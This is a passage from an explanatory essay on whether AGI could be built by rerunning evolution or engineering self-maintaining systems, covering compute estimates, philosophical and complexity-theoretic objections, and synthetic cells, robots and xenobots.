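But natural selection was a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. Much of the selection came from competition between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. Engineers could avoid some of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom can't tell whether that would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. The table shows how much the estimate depends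 on this reduction.

| Saving from a better search | Operations per second needed for one year | Years of growth needed from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ | 121 to 188 |
| 10⁵ | 10²⁹ to 10³⁹ | 87 to 154 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10²⁴ to 10³⁴ | 54 to 121 |
| 10²⁵ | 10⁹ to 10¹⁹ | 0 to 20 |

On the lowest estimate, a laptop would be enough, while the highest would require nearly two centuries of growth in computing power. The wait also depends on the growth rate, which companies can raise by buying more chips as well as better ones. If computing power grew tenfold every two years, the wait in the first row of the table would shrink to between 36 and 56 years, but nobody can keep multiplying spending by ten indefinitely.

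The estimate also leaves out the environment. Animals evolved in the real world, but a computer would have to simulate their bodies and surroundings as well as their brains. Simulating every molecule would be hopeless. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a much simpler world, designed to reward reasoning, would work better than an imitation of nature. Evolution in simple worlds has tended to level off, though, so nobody knows how simple such a world could be. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but they would live and reproduce in real time, so their evolution might take millions of years.

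So the figures don't predict when AGI will arrive, because engineers may build it another way. Ajeya Cotra, who studies when advanced AI may arrive, later used evolution's computation as an upper limit on what AGI would need, but that holds only if simulating the environment takes little computation and the Earth wasn't unusually lucky. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, repeating evolution reliably could mean simulating a million planets. The estimate isn't a lower limit either, because a better search could need far less computation than nature used.

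### Can people engineer what they can't model?

If no amount of computing could be enough, its cost would hardly matter. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend their book's claim that nobody can model the brain well enough to engineer it. They call the brain a complex system because its behaviour depends on context and its possible states keep changing.

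They base much of their case on *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the cases at once. Their example is a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average over all possible results grows by 5% a round, but a player who wins and loses equally often loses 10% every two rounds, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while a typical player has about 50 cents.

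People and their surroundings are non-ergodic in far more complicated ways. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a program trained on past data isn't guaranteed to cope with the future, because the future won't resemble the data closely enough. They are right that there is no guarantee, but natural selection also acted only on past environments, and it produced animals that can often cope with new ones.

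Unlike Rosen, they don't claim that living things do anything uncomputable. They accept that a computer might simulate a brain if someone supplied the equations and the starting state, but they think nobody could ever obtain these for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain couldn't predict an open environment. That standard is too high, because people can't predict one either, and a simulated brain that coped as well as a person would already be AGI in Beckstead's sense.

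Landgrebe and Smith also deny that engineers could get round the problem by building a machine that evolves. In their view, the machine's design would fix its possible states from the start, whereas the possible states of living things keep changing. This resembles Roli and colleagues' argument about fixed ontologies, and the same objection applies, since fixed low-level rules can still allow a wide range of outcomes.

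Starting a process also doesn't require an exact model of what it will produce. Ray had no model of a parasite when he started Tierra, and Thompson had none of the circuit he evolved. Parents have no model of their child's brain, though they start with living cells that can already build one. But without such a model, designers can't tell beforehand whether a simulated world contains everything evolution needs.

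Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine would break known laws of physics, and nobody has found a law that AGI would break. Rapaport similarly objects that they have shown only the limits of current mathematics. They cite eminent physicists who thought that mathematics would never advance far enough, but Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus.

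He also doubts that AGI needs such a complete model. Someone flying a hot-air balloon doesn't have to calculate the path of every gas atom, and that much detail would only get in the way. An AGI would only have to fall somewhere within the wide range of human abilities. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say nobody can model even a parrot solving an unfamiliar problem, at any level of accuracy. That fairly describes how little people understand parrots, but it doesn't show that people would need that understanding to build a machine that could solve such problems.

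Landgrebe and Smith are unimpressed by recent progress in AI, because models may have seen the test questions during training. They point out that in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the software benchmark used for the Darwin Gödel Machine. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. These findings are a good reason to distrust particular scores, but memorization can't explain AlphaEvolve's way of multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications, since there was no published solution to remember.

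### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that a program could think like a person but believe that nobody will ever find one. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is *intractable*, which means roughly that the time it takes grows explosively as the situations become more complicated.

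They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. She can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She needs only to produce a program of limited length that picks human-like behaviour somewhat more often than chance would.

The proof uses a puzzle that computer scientists already know to be intractable. Given a supply of questions with yes-or-no answers, the task is to determine whether some short program answers all of them correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing.

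1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for learning human behaviour.
2. Give the method the puzzle's questions as "situations" and the answers as "behaviour".
3. If a short program can answer every question, the method will find one that beats guessing. If no short program can, the method won't find one either.
4. Testing the result on new questions would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since the puzzle is intractable, Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

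Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 2. The puzzle's data can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, but a method that learns human behaviour doesn't have to work on all of them. If it had to, the same proof would show that no program can learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, which programs have learned to do. It would also show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

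Some data are too hard to learn from, such as the output of the scrambling formulas used in cryptography. But human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. A learning method can also have built-in tendencies that suit a particular kind of data, as the first networks to do well on ImageNet did.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it contains patterns as hard as the puzzle's. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, but Guerzhoy answers that the data could then include the written steps, which might make the algorithms much easier to learn. He claims only that nobody has proved AGI intractable, not that it is achievable.

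Even a repaired proof would have to be compatible with evolution having produced human minds in a few billion years. Its defenders could appeal to luck, since a search that almost always fails may still succeed on one planet among a vast number, and only that planet would have anyone to wonder about it. But the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is about learning from examples of human behaviour. Evolution had no such examples before there were humans, so the theorem sets no limit on what rerunning evolution could produce.

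## Can self-maintaining systems be built in matter?

Rerunning evolution on a computer would produce programs. Some people, including Jaeger, deny that a program could do what living things do but don't rule out, in principle, a physical system that could.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, distinguishes organisms from machines by their ability to maintain themselves. But he thinks a machine that could produce its own replacements might also meet this criterion, even if it had no intelligence.

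### Robots with something to lose

In 2000 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo tested a simulated robot inspired by Ashby's homeostat. It had two wheels, two light sensors and a small neural network.

1. Each artificial neuron had a range of acceptable activity. While its activity stayed within the range, its connections stayed the same. Outside the range, they began to change.
2. An evolutionary algorithm selected robots that drove towards lights and also kept their neurons within range.
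3. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which inverted the robot's vision. The robot turned away from the lights, and its connections began to change.
4. After a long period of change, some of the robots approached the lights again.

The robots had never experienced swapped sensors while evolving, so nobody had supplied the correction. But steady neurons don't guarantee that a robot will find lights, and evolution had linked the two because Di Paolo rewarded both. A robot that failed to readapt also lost nothing it needed to keep running.

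Animals can cope with stranger changes. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes tadpoles whose eyes researchers had moved to their tails. The nerves from these eyes reached the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpoles could still learn by sight. Flatworms exposed to barium, which blocks channels their cells need, lose their heads and then grow new ones that work in barium. The new heads differ from normal ones in the activity of only a handful of genes, out of tens of thousands.

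In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots vulnerable bodies. A robot made of soft material with sensors throughout could detect damage to itself, so some events would be good or bad for it. They hoped this would lead to something like feelings, but they hadn't built such a robot.

In 2022 they and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in software. They built a neural network that classified images, and what it classified could raise or lower its learning rate, so a mistake could harm its ability to learn. When the researchers kept changing which labels went with which images, this network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. This suggests that vulnerability can improve learning, although here the programmers decided what would cause harm.

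Robots built at Columbia University come closer to physical self-maintenance. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues described bar-shaped modules that crawl by lengthening and shortening, and join end to end with magnets. Robots made of these modules could grow by adding more and could replace faulty ones. The team called this "robot metabolism". One robot added a spare module, used it like a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. But the robots can't make the modules, which arrive complete with motors and a battery, whereas a cell builds its own enzymes from simpler molecules.

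### A bacterium with about half its genes

Biologists can start with a system that already maintains itself and replace parts of it. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell's machinery read the new DNA, and the cell's descendants became *M. mycoides*. The institute later removed almost all the DNA that the bacterium did not need in the laboratory.

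*Evolution of a minimal cell* (Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the bacterium with the reduced genome could still evolve. It has 493 genes, down from 901. It makes its own proteins and ribosomes, copies its DNA and divides, but it depends on a rich broth for many nutrients. Removing the genes had reduced its fitness by 53%, measured in direct competition with the 901-gene version.

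The team grew four populations of each version for 300 days, or 1,997 generations, moving 1% of each population to fresh broth every day. By the end, the minimal cells' average fitness was 0.998 times the fuller version's starting fitness. Unlike Di Paolo's robots, these cells produced their own variation. Mutations arose during copying, daughter cells inherited them, and selection kept some.

The bacteria make about three copying mistakes per 100 million letters, the highest rate recorded in a cellular organism. Their genome has about half a million letters, so they make one or two mistakes per hundred genomes copied. That is several times what Drake's rule predicts but well below Eigen's error threshold. The institute had removed eight repair genes and two copying genes without raising the rate, perhaps because it was already so high.

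A mutation that cuts short a protein involved in cell division evolved repeatedly. When Moger-Reischer and colleagues put it into the original minimal and non-minimal bacteria, it made both fitter, but it made the non-minimal cells larger and the minimal cells smaller. In the minimal cells, about a quarter of the genes that selection seemed to act on encode proteins of unknown function. So people can build a working genome without understanding all of it. This is evidence against premise 3 of the weak argument, at least if copying and deleting genes counts as programming.

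The experiment is weaker evidence about novelty, because the minimal cells recovered their ability to compete but the team didn't report a new ability comparable to eating citrate. The cells also inherited their working machinery from a natural cell, so in Marletto's terms, people had made the recipe but not the vehicle. In 2026 researchers reported putting a synthetic genome into bacteria whose own DNA they had destroyed with a drug, and the dead cells began to live and divide again. That is a more striking use of the same method, but people still hadn't made the vehicle.

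### Frog cells that gather others

Xenobots are made of frog cells that keep their natural genome but form a new body. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Levin and colleagues took skin cells from frog embryos and let them form balls of about 3,000 cells, which moved using tiny beating hairs on their surface. When the researchers put several balls in a dish with tens of thousands of loose frog cells, the balls pushed some of them into piles. The larger piles became swimming balls within about five days, and these could gather loose cells into new piles.

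Replication usually stopped after one or two rounds. The team used an evolutionary algorithm to test other shapes in a simulation and found that C-shaped parents should collect larger piles. When the researchers cut real xenobots into that shape, replication lasted up to four rounds.

Xenobots can swim and heal cuts, using energy stored in the egg their cells came from. Researchers supplied the loose cells that formed each new generation. No cells, and therefore no genes, pass from parent to offspring, and the offspring don't inherit a parent's C shape. Xenobots therefore reproduce a form without showing the inherited variation that evolution needs.

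### A cell assembled from parts

The newest attempts start with molecules. In July 2026 Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell that grows, copies its DNA and divides. Their paper had not yet been peer reviewed. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* reports that other researchers had achieved these functions separately, but that division had long been an obstacle.

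The engineer Jonathan Calles, in *SpudCell, what is that?*, explains how it works.

1. *Copying.* A bubble of fatty membrane holds seven rings of DNA, about 90,000 base pairs in all. An enzyme from a virus copies them.
2. *Making proteins.* The cell reads its DNA with a standard mixture that includes 36 proteins, plus ribosomes and other molecules. The DNA encodes 31 of the 36. One of the five missing proteins accounts for about half the mixture's protein by weight.
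3. *Feeding.* The cell makes a protein that sits in its membrane and catches smaller bubbles, which the researchers add. The bubbles merge with the cell, delivering more membrane and more of the protein-making mixture.
4. *Dividing.* A version of the same membrane protein binds other proteins in the surrounding liquid. As these crowd together, they bend the membrane until a daughter cell breaks off.

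The crowding proteins also come from outside. In most of the evolution tests, the researchers instead divided the cells by forcing them through small holes after 12 hours of growth.

To test selection, the team changed some cells' DNA so that they produced more of the feeding protein. After five rounds, these cells were about 60% of the population, or 70% when food was scarce. If the two kinds started in equal numbers, the altered cells gained on the others by about 8% a round when food was plentiful and 18% when it was scarce. University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) fairly describes this as selection and competition, although the researchers had made the variation themselves. Adamala told Quanta Magazine that the copying enzyme is too accurate to produce useful mutations, so she needs a less accurate one that still doesn't ruin the genome.

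SpudCells also lose genes. When a cell divides, its rings of DNA are distributed at random, and after five rounds only about 30% of cells still have all seven. If every cell began with a full set and the rate of loss was constant, about 21% of complete cells lost part of their genome in each round. By Eigen's reasoning, complete cells would have to multiply about 27% faster than incomplete ones to persist in the population. Selection may not provide that advantage, because a cell that loses the gene for one of the supplied proteins still gets the protein in its food.

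The ribosomes, taken from *E. coli*, are another weakness. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* reports that the cells falter after five rounds, perhaps because the ribosomes deteriorate or become too diluted. Building ribosomes would require dozens more proteins and RNA strands that assemble in the right order. Calles, whose own company develops synthetic cells, calls the work a landmark but says that SpudCell "does not reproduce", because it doesn't make most of its parts.

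Other groups have made progress on single functions. Yamagishi, Sonoyama and colleagues (2026), in *A self-replicating artificial module-genome that generates bacterial chromosome replication system in vitro*, made a ring of DNA that encodes all 26 proteins of a system for copying it, and showed that it could replicate outside a cell. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* combines DNA copying with four enzymes that make membrane molecules, though the researchers supply the ingredients. The droplets in *DNA affects the phenotype of fuel-dependent coacervate droplets* grow when they receive chemical fuel and dissolve when it runs out. Like organisms, they need a constant supply of energy to persist, but this alone doesn't let them make their own parts.

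Synthetic systems have also begun to select among random mutations. In *Autocatalytic selection of gene functions in synthetic cells*, Sierra Heras and Danelon (2026) linked a gene's function to DNA copying, so that a more active version of the gene caused more copies of itself to be made. Their system could pick out working genes from a randomly mutated collection. This is closer to evolution than SpudCell's single planned change, but the variation came from a collection the researchers had made beforehand, not from a cell's own ongoing copying errors.

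### Is there a boundary between machines and organisms?

SpudCell's makers can list all its ingredients, which makes it sound like a machine, but they want to turn it into an organism. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin treats "machine" and "organism" as proposals for how to deal with a system, so he thinks it is a mistake to ask which one a system really is. Treating the body as a machine works for a surgeon replacing a hip but not for a psychotherapist. Researchers have to find out by experiment which approach works best for a cell or a robot.

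Levin objects that people who say living things aren't machines seldom define "machine". They may mean a 20th-century factory robot or anything that engineers could ever build. He asks how they would classify a being that was half human cells and half engineered circuits. Like Moravec and Chalmers, he sees no reason why engineers couldn't do what evolution did. (His laboratory receives research funding from a company that works on AI inspired by biology, as Pezzulo and Levin disclose.)

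His examples make a sharp division between natural and engineered things look hopeless. But people who stress self-production can draw the boundary by whether a system makes its own parts. Whether a cell makes its own ribosomes doesn't depend on how anyone approaches it. SpudCell falters after five rounds whether biologists call it a machine or an organism, while the minimal bacterium was still growing after nearly 2,000 generations.

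Levin could reply that self-production comes in degrees, since the minimal bacterium needs a rich broth and people can't make most of their own vitamins. Rosen's distinction between materials and makers still separates the bacterium from SpudCell. The broth supplies the bacterium mainly with materials, which its own enzymes and ribosomes turn into new parts, while the bubbles that feed SpudCell supply the enzymes and ribosomes themselves. A synthetic cell could close this gap gradually by making first its missing proteins and later its ribosomes. Vitamins blur the distinction between materials and makers slightly, because many of them help enzymes work.

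A boundary of this kind would tell engineers what SpudCell still lacks, whether or not intelligence depends on it.

### Does a rearranged organism count as artificial?

Xenobots are artificial in the sense that people hadn't seen their shape or way of replicating in any frog, and a computer program designed the best of them. But people made them by arranging living parts, as they do when they graft an apple tree. The cells could already repair themselves and turn food into working parts, so xenobots provide little evidence about whether people can build a self-maintaining system.

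The minimal bacterium is a harder case, because a machine assembled the DNA from which its ancestors grew. But people copied nearly all of the sequence from nature and relied on a living cell to read it first. SpudCell's construction is the most artificial of the three, since people put its functions together, though its ribosomes come from bacteria and its copying enzyme from a virus.

Disqualifying a synthetic cell because its parts evolved would be too strict. If a later version of SpudCell made its own ribosomes, kept its genome together and passed on its own mutations, people would have built a self-maintaining system from evolved parts that couldn't maintain themselves. They might still not know how to design such parts from scratch.
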